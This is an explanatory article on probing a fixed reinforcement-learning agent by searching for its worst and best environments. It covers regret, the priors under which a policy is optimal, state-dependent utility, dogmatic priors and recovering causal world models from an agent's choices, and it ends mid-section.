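# Probing a fixed agent with its best and worst environments

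## What it means to probe a fixed agent with chosen environments

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a program that drives a simulated car, a robot in a warehouse, or a person guessing the next flip of a coin. An evaluator probes a fixed agent by leaving it unchanged and searching a set of possible environments for the ones where it scores lowest and highest. The distance from these extremes to the agent's average score shows how much variation the average leaves out. Some researchers also treat the extremes as evidence of what the agent assumes about the world, an inference that is much harder to justify.

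Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about agents that learn from reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic setting as a loop in which the agent acts, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state, which determines its next action. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into an action. The environment, here written M, is everything that determines what the agent observes and what reward it gets.

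The return is the total reward the agent collects in one run. Researchers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The policy and the environment may both involve chance, so the same pair can produce different returns on different runs. The expected return is the average over that chance. It can be written J(π, M), the notation Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) use in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* for the performance of a policy π in an environment M.

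An agent can change in two ways. Its internal state changes with every observation, as when a maze-running program keeps track of the dead ends it has visited. Its policy can also change, more slowly, when a learning algorithm adjusts the weights of its neural network. In a fixed agent, the internal state still changes but the policy does not. The agent can react to a maze while inside it, but it starts every maze in the same way.

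The environment class is the set of environments the search can choose from. In practice it is usually a template with free parameters, and each setting of the parameters is one member of the class. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid in which the start, the goal and the obstacles can go anywhere. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses a football simulation in which the free parameters are the starting positions of the ball and twenty players.

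The two searches are then easy to state:

- worst environment: the M in the class that makes J(π, M) as small as possible
- best environment: the M in the class that makes J(π, M) as large as possible

The policy π stays the same throughout. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead holds the environment fixed and looks for the policy that maximises J.

The usual way to evaluate an agent is to draw environments at random from some distribution and report the mean of J. This mean is the right measure if you expect the agent to meet environments from that same distribution, but it can be a poor guide to performance in a single environment. For instance, *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett, Cobb and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a simulated harvesting task, one layout lowered a group of trained agents' average from 0.61 to 0.05 and another raised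 it to 0.92.

Probing also resembles adversarial training, in which one program builds hard environments while another learns to handle them. The searches can look nearly identical, but adversarial training produces a better policy by updating it after every batch of environments, so a weakness found early may be gone an hour later. Probing keeps the policy fixed and produces a description of it.

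Training and evaluation call for keeping different environments. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), a method for training navigation agents, generates environments that expose the current policy's weaknesses. It then runs the policy five times in each candidate and keeps those where the policy succeeds two or three times, because an environment the policy almost never solves yields little successful experience to learn from. The same filter would discard the worst environments, which an evaluator is trying to find.

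### Return and regret in two corridors

An invented example shows what the searches return. An agent stands at a junction between a left and a right corridor and cannot see to the end of either. One corridor may have a goal worth 1 at its end, and the goal's value shrinks the longer the agent takes to reach it. The class has four worlds: in L the goal is on the left, in R it is on the right, in N there is no goal, and in F the agent receives a reward of 1 at the start whatever it does.

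A left-first policy tries the left corridor and doubles back if it finds nothing. A right-first policy does the reverse. Reaching the goal directly gives a return of 0.9, and reaching it after a wrong turn gives 0.5.

| World | Left-first return | Right-first return | Best possible return | Left-first regret | Right-first regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (goal left) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
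| R (goal right) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| N (no goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (free reward) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By raw return, the left-first agent's worst world is N and its best is F. Every policy scores 0 in N and 1 in F, so the right-first agent has the same worst and best worlds, as would an agent that stood still. We therefore learn nothing about the agent from finding these worlds. The average return doesn't distinguish the two agents either, since both average 0.6 over the four equally weighted worlds.

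Regret removes this problem for the worst-case environment. A policy's regret in an environment is the best possible policy's return there minus its own. In N the best possible return is 0, so an agent that gets 0 has no regret. In F every agent gets the maximum return, so none has any regret. The left-first agent's regret is highest in R, at 0.4, and the right-first agent's is highest in L. The worst environment now depends on the agent and shows which direction it tries first.

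The same thing happens in much larger classes. When Dennis and colleagues rewarded an adversary for lowering an agent's return, it had an incentive to build mazes whose goal no agent could reach, which are versions of N. In another of their experiments, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once they lifted the limits on its strength, the return-lowering adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing from an impossible task. These were training experiments, but the argument also applies to a fixed agent. Samvelyan and colleagues make it for agents whose training is over, where high regret means that the agent did not take a better decision that was available. More recently, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses regret to diagnose weaknesses in a trained football policy.

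Regret is less helpful for finding a best world. The left-first agent has zero regret in L, N and F, although its choice of corridor matters only in L among these three. One remedy is to subtract a different policy's return from the agent's. The left-first return minus the right-first return is +0.4 in L, −0.4 in R and 0 in the other two worlds, so the maximum and minimum show where the agent's habit of going left first helps and where it hurts.

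Outside toy examples, nobody knows the best possible return, so the agent often has to be compared with another policy. Samvelyan and colleagues use a collection of reference policies, whose returns stand in for the unknown optimum. If a reference policy beats the agent by some margin, the true regret is at least that large, because the best possible policy does at least as well as the reference. If the reference does worse, we learn nothing about the regret. In the corridors, a right-first reference gives the exact regret of 0.4 in R, but an estimate of −0.4 in L, where the true value is 0. A left-first reference would show no gap anywhere, so it would not reveal the agent's habit. References are useful to the extent that they differ from the agent, and they need not be strong players overall.

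An agent can have a regret of 0.4 without having made a mistake. The 0.9 in the "best possible" column for R is the score of a policy that happens to go right. No single policy can score 0.9 in both L and R, because the agent cannot see the goal from the junction. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected score of 0.7 in each environment, and so a regret of 0.2 in each, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

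Godara and colleagues use a less strict standard. Their general definition compares a policy with the one that does best on average over a distribution of tasks, and in their experiment the reference is an idealised learner that has to infer the details of each task as it goes. If L and R are equally likely, the left-first agent averages 0.7 over the two worlds, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. By this standard, its regrets in the two worlds cancel out, and it has nothing to improve. Both standards are legitimate, but a reported regret is hard to interpret without knowing which one the evaluator used.

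The choice between average return, worst return and worst regret is older than machine learning. Dennis and colleagues match the three to rules for making decisions under ignorance: the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace and treats all possibilities as equally likely; Wald's maximin rule, which ranks options only by their lowest payoff; and Savage's minimax regret. They also give a two-world example in which maximin goes wrong. Policy A gets 0 in both worlds, and policy B gets 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin favors A because its worst return is higher, even though B's return is 100 higher in the first world and only 1 lower in the second. So worst-case return can mislead even when an evaluator only wants to rank two agents.

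### Why the class must be restricted

Allowing every conceivable environment makes the result of an evaluation worthless. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) take any computable policy that chooses between two actions, up and down, and define an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 0 at every step, while an agent that always did the opposite would get 1. The environment is computable because the policy is. Lattimore and Hutter use this construction to show that no computable policy comes to perform optimally, even on average in the long run, in every computable environment.

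Measuring regret doesn't help against this construction, because the policy's regret is 1, the largest value possible when rewards are between 0 and 1. The same construction works on every deterministic policy, good or bad, and produces an environment that rewards the actions the policy doesn't take. Inspecting that environment shows an evaluator what the agent does, which was already known, but not why. Randomising the policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an environment can reward whichever of the two actions the policy is less likely to take, which limits the policy's expected reward to at most half of what is available.

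The search for a best environment becomes trivial in the same way. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that for every deterministic policy there is an environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. In the simplest version, the agent loses all chance of success if it ever deviates from the policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a subtler environment, which behaves like an ordinary mixture of computable environments as long as the agent follows a given policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

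Averaging over all computable environments does not avoid this difficulty either, because the result depends on how the environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable choice of weights brings any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

The evaluator therefore has to fix a class of environments that does not depend on the policy under test, and the classes in use are often narrow. Godara and colleagues describe each of their prediction tasks with four numbers. A search over four numbers cannot construct an environment by inverting the agent's policy, so any bad case it finds has a structure one can describe, such as a long stable stretch with a rare switch.

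Restricting the class of environments also limits what the search can find. If the evaluator had left R out of the corridor example, the left-first agent would have zero regret in every remaining world and would look faultless. If the evaluator had instead added a world in which the goal is on the right and the left corridor ends in a trap, the agent would get 0 there, its regret would be 0.9, and that world would replace R as its worst. An agent's worst environment is always relative to a particular class of environments and a particular score.

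### What "implicit belief" means

An implicit belief here means a prior or a model of the world under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal. A prior is a probability distribution over environments, held before any observation. The left-first policy is optimal if, for example, L is more likely than R, so the expectation that the goal is on the left is one of the agent's implicit beliefs. The definition does not require the agent to represent this expectation internally, so it applies even if a programmer simply wrote "turn left".

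McGregor and colleagues formalize this idea mathematically. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining what a system does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. If a policy is optimal for some environment, they consider it permissible to treat the policy as if it believed it was in that environment. They do not claim that the agent thinks or reasons about this belief. Their framework also does not distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world, although a person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49.

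Attributions of this kind are rarely unique, and some are silly. For example, we can attribute to any deterministic agent the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would often usefully explain a real agent, and they say that their framework cannot yet rank attributions. Each attribution also combines a belief with an objective, and different combinations can produce the same behavior. An agent that goes left because it expects the goal there behaves just like one that gets a small bonus for walking left. The corridor example avoids this ambiguity only because it stipulates the reward.

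Still, an agent's behaviour can carry information about the world it fits. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from complete ignorance of how an environment responds to actions and calculates how much one learns from being told that a certain policy is optimal in it for a given goal. Any one policy is optimal in only a small share of possible environments, so learning that it is optimal rules out the rest. The information gained is n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions available in each, which gives ten bits for ten states and two actions. The calculation assumes that the policy is optimal and that the goal is known, but an evaluator usually can't assume either about a trained agent. An agent that does badly in R may expect the goal on the left or may just be bad at turning right.

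## What best and worst environments can say about beliefs in theory

Some policies are not optimal under any prior, so they have no implicit belief to find. Statisticians and game theorists worked out decades ago that a policy is optimal for some prior unless an alternative does better in every environment of the class. The alternatives include mixtures, which pick one of several policies at random before the run begins.

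### When some prior makes a policy optimal

A policy or mixture of policies strictly dominates another policy if it has a higher expected return in every environment. With finitely many policies and environments, a policy is optimal for some prior exactly when no other policy or mixture strictly dominates it. Battigalli calls this equivalence the Wald–Pearce lemma in *Justifiability and Dominance* (2026). The game theorist David Pearce published it in 1984 and cited earlier versions from statistics.

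An example of Battigalli's shows why mixtures matter when checking for dominance. Action a yields 4 in one state of the world and 1 in the other, action b yields 1 and 4, and action c yields 2 in both. Neither a nor b beats c in both states, but c is not the best choice under any belief about the states, because a yields at least 2.5 on average if its good state has a probability of at least one half, and b does otherwise. A fair coin toss between a and b yields 2.5 on average in either state, so it strictly dominates c. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) points out that if mixtures are left out, a strategy can be optimal under no belief even though no other strategy dominates it.

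Half of the proof is easy. If some mixture earns more than the policy π in every environment, it also earns more on average under every prior, so π is never optimal. For the other half, suppose that under every prior some alternative beats π. The winning alternative may differ from prior to prior, whereas dominance requires a single one that wins everywhere. Von Neumann's minimax theorem supplies it. Write J(π, p) for the average of J(π, M) when the environment M is drawn from the prior p. Then, for alternatives α that may be mixtures,

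min over p of max over α of [J(α, p) − J(π, p)] = max over α of min over M of [J(α, M) − J(π, M)].

The left side is positive when every prior leaves room for improvement on π, and the right side is positive when one α improves on π in every environment. Since the two sides are equal, either both conditions hold or neither does. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) describe the equation as a game in which nature picks a belief and the agent picks an alternative.

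Abraham Wald proved a closely related result for statistical procedures in the 1940s. A procedure is admissible if no other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, every admissible procedure is optimal for some prior or a limit of procedures that are. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the conditions as compactness, lower semicontinuity and a closed risk set. Roughly, the possibilities must not run off to infinity, losses must not jump upwards at a limit, and any performance that procedures can approach must be one that some procedure achieves.

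*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) develops a geometric picture of the theorem. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its losses in the different environments. Mixtures of policies fill in the space between the points, so the set is convex, and the admissible policies lie on its lower boundary. At each of these policies, a flat surface can touch the set without cutting into it. The tilt of the surface gives the weights of the environments in a prior that makes the policy optimal. Where the boundary has a corner, the surface can have a range of tilts, so a range of priors makes the policy optimal.

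These conditions always hold for finite lists of policies and environments, but they can fail elsewhere. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that in noncompact settings there are generally admissible procedures that are not optimal for any prior. The textbook example is using the average of a sample to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, when that mean could be any number. The sample average is admissible under squared error, but it is optimal only in the limit of ever flatter priors.

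### The test as a linear programme

An evaluator can find a fitting prior, or prove that none exists, with a linear programme: a calculation that minimises a quantity subject to constraints without products or powers of the unknowns. The unknowns are a weight p(M) for each environment and a number g. The evaluator minimises g under these constraints:

- the weights are zero or more and add up to 1
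- for every alternative policy π′, the sum over M of p(M) × [J(π′, M) − J(π, M)] is at most g

Here g is the most the agent could gain by switching to another policy if p were true. It cannot be negative, because the alternatives include π itself. If the minimum is zero, the weights form a prior under which π is optimal. If the minimum is positive, π is not optimal under any prior over the class, and the solution also gives a mixture of policies that beats π by at least that amount in every environment. For Battigalli's action c, the minimum is 0.5, reached when the two states are equally likely, and the coin toss between a and b beats c by 0.5 in both states. The evaluator therefore gets either a prior or a better policy, and anyone can check the result by hand.

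The number g is the agent's expected regret in the less strict sense, measured against the best single policy under the prior. Averaging the stricter regrets from the separate environments would be misleading. At even odds between L and R, the left-first agent's stricter regrets average 0.2, but g is zero because no single policy does better.

Listing every alternative is the hard part, since an agent that faces 20 separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a million deterministic policies to compare. One can start from a short list, solve for the prior, compute the best policy under that prior, add it to the list and repeat until the new policy no longer improves on the agent. Stopping early makes g too small. A positive g from a short list still proves that no prior fits, but a zero may only mean that the list lacks the policy that would have made g positive.

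Enlarging the environment class also lowers g or leaves it unchanged, because there are more priors to choose from. A policy that fits no prior over one class may fit a prior over a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* accordingly states the lemma relative to a chosen set of possibilities.

The test applies to a whole policy and can give the wrong answer when an evaluator applies it to a single run. De Oliveira and Lamba give the example of a chief executive who invests 1 in a project and then pulls out. The executive loses 1 whether conditions turn out good or bad, and staying out would have cost nothing, so the sequence of actions looks dominated. But the executive may have had good news before investing and bad news afterwards. Completing the project would have earned 2 in good conditions, so the good news could have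 made investing worthwhile. If more than two-thirds of a large group of such executives invest and pull out, however, the gains of the rest cannot cover the losses, and no flow of information makes the group's behaviour rational. Similarly, an agent that walks halfway down a corridor and turns back may have learned something on the way, so that run alone does not show that its policy is dominated.

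### Which priors fit the corridor agents

In the corridor example, left-first beats right-first in L by the same margin as it loses in R, so it is optimal for every prior with P(L) at least P(R). All the policies below get 0 in N and 1 in F.

| Policy | Return in L | Return in R | Priors that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 0.9 | 0.5 | P(L) at least P(R) |
| Right-first | 0.5 | 0.9 | P(R) at least P(L) |
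| Coin toss between the two | 0.7 | 0.7 | P(L) equal to P(R) |
| Left-first with a wasted step | 0.8 | 0.4 | P(L) and P(R) both zero |

By symmetry, the left-first policy is optimal for half of all possible priors over the four worlds. Finding its worst world, R, only narrows the agent's beliefs to that half. An agent that is 99% sure of L and one that thinks L and R are equally likely can have the same return in every world, so no search of this class can tell them apart.

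A trained agent is rarely exactly optimal for anything, and allowing for this enlarges the set of priors that fit its behavior. If the evaluator accepts any prior under which the agent could gain at most 0.04 by switching, left-first also fits priors in which R's probability exceeds L's by up to 0.1.

The last policy in the table goes left first but dawdles, so it loses 0.1 in both L and R. Plain left-first does better under any prior that gives L or R any weight. The linear programme still returns zero for the dawdling policy, because it is optimal for an agent that is certain of N, where no action makes a difference. No policy strictly dominates it, since none can score above 0 in N. Every policy therefore passes if the class contains even one unsolvable world.

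*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) gives the condition that catches such cases. An action is never the only best choice under any belief if and only if some mixture of the other actions does at least as well in every world. The dawdler fails this stricter test because it can tie for best but is never the only best choice. The paper also shows that the two kinds of dominance coincide for generic payoffs, meaning all but a negligible set. Environment classes with unsolvable members are among the exceptions, and automatic generators often produce such members. The evaluator can either drop N and F from the class, which raises the dawdler's g from 0 to 0.1, or require every world to have some minimum weight. With a minimum of 0.01 each, g is 0.002.

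The evaluator has to change the stakes to learn more than the direction of the agent's bet. Suppose a sign at the junction shows a number k, and going right first in R now gains 0.4 × k over going left first. A rational agent goes left as long as 0.4 × P(L) is at least 0.4 × k × P(R), which means the odds of L against R are at least k. An agent that goes left for small k and switches at k = 3 acts as if the odds of L were 3 to 1. If it goes left at k = 2 and right at k = 4, those two trials place its odds between 2 and 4. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the same method with a choice between two medical treatments. Theorems that recover an agent's transition probabilities from its choices build on similar comparisons.

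The method assumes that the sign is not itself a clue to the goal's location. If high numbers were correlated with goals on the right during training, the agent's odds change as the evaluator raises k, and the switching point gives only the odds at k = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 between L and R don't determine their probabilities, which could be 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.03 and 0.01 with N and F sharing the rest. An exit at the junction that gives a fixed reward c would narrow this down. At those odds, entering the corridors is worth 0.9 × P(L) + 0.5 × P(R), or 3.2 × P(R), apart from the free reward in F. An agent that starts taking the exit at c = 0.32 therefore acts as if P(R) were 0.1 and P(L) 0.3, which leaves 0.6 for N and F together. No choice at this junction can show how the agent divides that 0.6 between N and F, because the exit adds c in both worlds and the corridors add nothing in either, so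 the division never affects what the agent does.

### Least favourable priors

So far, doing badly in R has meant that the agent bet against R, but it can mean something else if the agent guards against its worst case.

The coin-tossing policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, 0.2 in both L and R. The least favourable prior is the one that forces the highest average regret on the agent. If L is certain, left-first has no regret. If L and R are equally likely, every way of choosing between the corridors has an average regret of 0.2, counting regret separately in each world. No prior over the four worlds forces a higher average, so the even prior on L and R is the least favourable. Both values are 0.2 because of the minimax theorem. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret behaves like one that believes the least favourable prior, even if it has no opinion about where the goal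 is.

A search for the coin-tosser's worst worlds returns L and R, tied at 0.2. The coin-tosser hedges between these two worlds, giving up some return in each to protect itself in the other. The left-first agent's only worst world is R, at 0.4, and it makes no provision for R. If an evaluator reports only that R is among an agent's worst worlds, readers cannot tell whether the agent took R seriously or neglected it.

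Ties for the highest regret can suggest that a policy minimises worst-case regret. Such a policy has the same, maximal regret in every world to which the least favourable prior gives weight. There are at least two such worlds unless the regret is zero, because some policy would do perfectly under a prior concentrated on one world. If only one world has the highest regret, the policy therefore does not minimise worst-case regret, provided that the search has covered the class and policies may randomise.

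Dennis and colleagues connect these ideas to adversarial training. They show that when the adversary and the agent reach equilibrium, so that neither can gain by changing alone, the adversary produces the environments with the highest regret. Its mixture of environments is then a least favourable prior for the class, although real training may stop well short of equilibrium. They also prove that if successes and failures are clearly separated in reward, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret leads to a policy that also succeeds wherever success is possible. An agent that fails in a solvable environment of such a class is therefore not minimising worst-case regret. Regularised policies, trained with a penalty such as one for being too predictable, hedge against an implied adversary of their own, which one can calculate exactly in small models.

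### Beliefs and values in the same choice

All of these calculations assume that the agent's reward is known, which is the main weakness of inferring beliefs from behaviour. An agent that thinks L and R equally likely but values reward in L three times as much as reward in R also goes left first until k reaches 3. In general, if reward in L is worth v times as much to the agent, it goes left first as long as v times the odds of L is at least k. The switching point therefore reveals only the product of v and the odds. A switching point of 3 fits odds of 3 to 1 with v = 1, even odds with v = 3, and odds of 1 to 3 with v = 9. In the last case, the agent goes left first even though it expects the goal to be on the right.

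Economists call this state-dependent utility. A homeowner may buy fire insurance at poor odds without expecting a fire, because money is worth more to someone whose house has burned down. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) treats state-dependent utility as the main problem for identifying beliefs through preferences, and argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

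Reinforcement learning creates the same ambiguity. Training maximises average reward, so each environment counts in proportion to how often it appears and how much reward is at stake there. The best policy would be the same whether goals on the left were three times as common as goals on the right, or equally common but worth three times as much. The trained policy therefore need not contain any information about which of these was true in training.

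Watching the agent learn does not help either. Suppose it sees a clue that is three times as likely in R as in L. An agent with odds of 3 to 1 and equal values moves to even odds and becomes indifferent at k = 1. An agent with even odds and v = 3 moves to odds of 1 to 3, so the product of its odds and v is also 1. Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so they keep making the same choices after any amount of evidence.

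One solution is to let the agent influence which world it is in. If it could give up some reward to move a visible goal from the right corridor to the left at the same distance, an agent with v = 3 would do so and one with v = 1 would not. Baccelli (2019) reports in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that, according to the literature, the problem is solvable only when the decision-maker has such influence. Baccelli disputes both this and the view that all models of belief are equally exposed to the problem.

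An evaluator can also define the 3-to-1 odds as the agent's implicit belief relative to a stated reward. This describes the policy consistently, but it is a claim about the agent only if the agent's choices track that reward. Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt its training reward as its goal, especially when deployment differs from training.

### If the agent may be irrational

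Inference is even harder if the agent can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. They show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner always turns the reward function into the policy. An observer who already knows the whole policy learns nothing from watching the agent in more environments.

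Their argument is about rewards, but it also applies to beliefs. The left-first agent may be certain of L and trying to maximise its return. It may instead be certain of R and trying to minimise its return, since going left in R earns 0.5 instead of 0.9. Or it may have no aims and turn left anyway.

Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues against choosing the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given the policy, a planner that ignores rewards and always follows the policy takes very little extra code. So does a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does, together with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Both explanations are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. Flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner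 pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives also produces the same policy, with almost no extra code.

They then argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this step as a conjecture. They conclude that inferring what someone wants requires "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply, such as a view of what counts as roughly rational.

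Critics have replied that the argument would also count against preferring simple laws in physics. A law that lists every event could explain the history of the universe, yet physicists do well by preferring simple ones. The critics add that even if the sensible explanation is long, it may still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, provided the behaviour really comes from the wants and way of planning it describes. Defenders answer that one can predict behaviour without splitting it into wants and planning, so there is no reason to expect the shortest predictor to contain the split. They also point to the sign flip, and here they seem to be right. Even if the critics are correct about the other strange explanations, we cannot tell whether the agent wants the goal or wants to avoid it by preferring short explanations.

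In practice an evaluator resolves the sign flip by assuming that the agent is trying to get the reward it was trained on. The evaluator can predict the agent's choice at the same junction tomorrow from its policy alone, without knowing its beliefs. But predicting what the agent will do in a world outside the class requires choosing among explanations that agree on everything observed so far.

Armstrong and Mindermann also mention that an apparent bias may be optimal in some "ancestral" distribution of environments. They consider this approach extremely difficult to apply to people, and they note that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. A trained agent is easier in one respect, because its developer may have a record of its training environments and can compare their frequencies with the priors that fit its behaviour.

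### The dogmatic prior

If the environment class is rich enough, every policy passes the test, so passing does not distinguish one policy from another. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is admissible in the class of all computable environments. For any rival policy, there is a point where the two policies first choose different actions. Some environment leads to that point, then gives reward 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate. These environments need only finitely many states, so the problem already arises in much smaller classes.

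*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) reports a similar result in economics, for a policymaker who must decide whether to adopt a treatment. If unlimited data would reveal the treatment's effect, the only admissible rules are threshold rules, which adopt the treatment if an estimate exceeds some cutoff. But every decision rule is admissible if even unlimited data would leave a range of possible effects.

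Leike and Hutter also show how badly an agent can behave while remaining rational given its beliefs. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed. It starts with a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. AIXI is not computable, but it reasons without error.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. It combines an ordinary mixture of environments with a "hell" version, which is identical until the agent first deviates from the policy and then gives no reward forever. The two versions produce the same observations as long as the agent obeys, so an obedient agent never gets evidence against hell. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the policy to a dogmatic ideology that the agent follows for fear of hell.

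Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that every expected return lies between 0 and 1, and choose a small number ε. While the agent follows the chosen policy, its probability for hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), and the remaining ε/(1 + ε) is on the ordinary mixture. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. The expected value of deviating is then at most about 0.0099, even if deviating would earn the highest possible reward forever in the ordinary mixture. The agent will therefore keep to the chosen policy as long as it expects a return of more than 0.01 from it.

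For example, the chosen policy might predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior makes the same predictions, so it scores 1/3 on average, while random guessing scores 1/2. In a problem with several slot machines, AIXI with such a prior can stay forever with any machine whose average payout is above zero. The dogmatic prior fails to hold an agent that cares only about the next reward, since a threat about the future cannot deter it.

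An evaluator who tested such an agent would find that its behaviour fits a prior perfectly, and also that its regret is enormous in environments where a small departure from the dogma would earn a lot of reward. These findings are compatible because the agent does the best it can under a terrible prior.

More exploration can free the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee good long-run performance can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also makes beliefs harder to infer, because a single choice may reflect one random draw rather than the probabilities the agent assigns across all environments.

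*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) averages an agent's performance over the designer's uncertainty about the world, instead of grading the agent by its own prior. An agent therefore gets no credit for fearing hell unless the designer has the same fear.

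## Recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices

In the corridor example, changing the number on the sign narrowed down the agent's odds because each number gave it a slightly different choice. Theorems published since 2024 extend this idea by showing that if an agent chooses well across a large enough set of related problems, its choices alone determine a detailed model of how its environment works.

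### Switching points and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and must keep doing well after someone intervenes on its environment. An intervention changes how a variable gets its value, for instance by fixing it, without changing how the other variables get theirs. The agent knows which intervention is in force but cannot practise in the changed environment. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

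Levine's example of the two treatments, given here with invented numbers, shows how the theorem works. A disease has two types that look alike. Treatment A cures only type 1, treatment B cures only type 2, and the agent scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Patients who have taken a certain drug have type 1 with probability p. The agent gives them A, which shows only that it acts as if p were at least one half.

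To find p, the evaluator mixes two interventions. The patient takes the drug with probability q, and otherwise the evaluator sets the disease to type 2. The agent knows q but not which intervention a patient received. The probability of type 1 is q × p, so a good agent chooses B when q is small and switches to A when q × p passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

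The evaluator then does the same for patients without the drug. If the result is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the drug influences the type. Finally, the evaluator can leave drug-taking as it is and find the overall frequency of type 1. If this is 0.6, and nothing else affects both drug-taking and the type, the evaluator can infer, without asking the agent about drug use, that 60% of patients take the drug, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

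Richens and Everitt prove that questions of this kind can recover the whole causal model of the variables that influence the agent's score. If the agent is optimal under every mixture of interventions in a broad class, its choices reveal which of these variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The proof works backwards from the score, recovering the probabilities for the direct causes first and then for the causes of those causes, with a switching point for each unknown. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems. The exceptions depend on coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes spread but never their average.

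If the agent's regret is at most δ instead of zero, it may switch anywhere that the two options differ by no more than δ. With δ = 0.05 in the treatment example, the switching point could lie between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the evaluator's estimate of p between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt show that the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and that the recovered model may leave out weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

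The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. The evaluator must know how the agent values each outcome, because otherwise the agent's beliefs can't be separated from its values. The agent's decision also must not change the variables its score depends on, which excludes most reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. Levine points out that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents this model internally.

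### Agents that accept many goals

An agent that moves through a maze or stacks boxes changes its surroundings with every action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for such agents by keeping the environment the same and varying the agent's goal.

An optimal policy for a single goal does not contain enough information to recover the agent's environment. With n states and m actions, it contains n log m bits about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, but a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* derives the n log m figure from a symmetry. If two actions swap effects, the optimal policy swaps them too, so each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal in an equally large set of environments.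 Someone who knows only the policy can identify the set, but not which environment in it is the agent's.

Richens and colleagues therefore study a goal-conditioned agent, whose policy takes both a goal and the history so far as input. The agent sees the environment's full state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities stay constant. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

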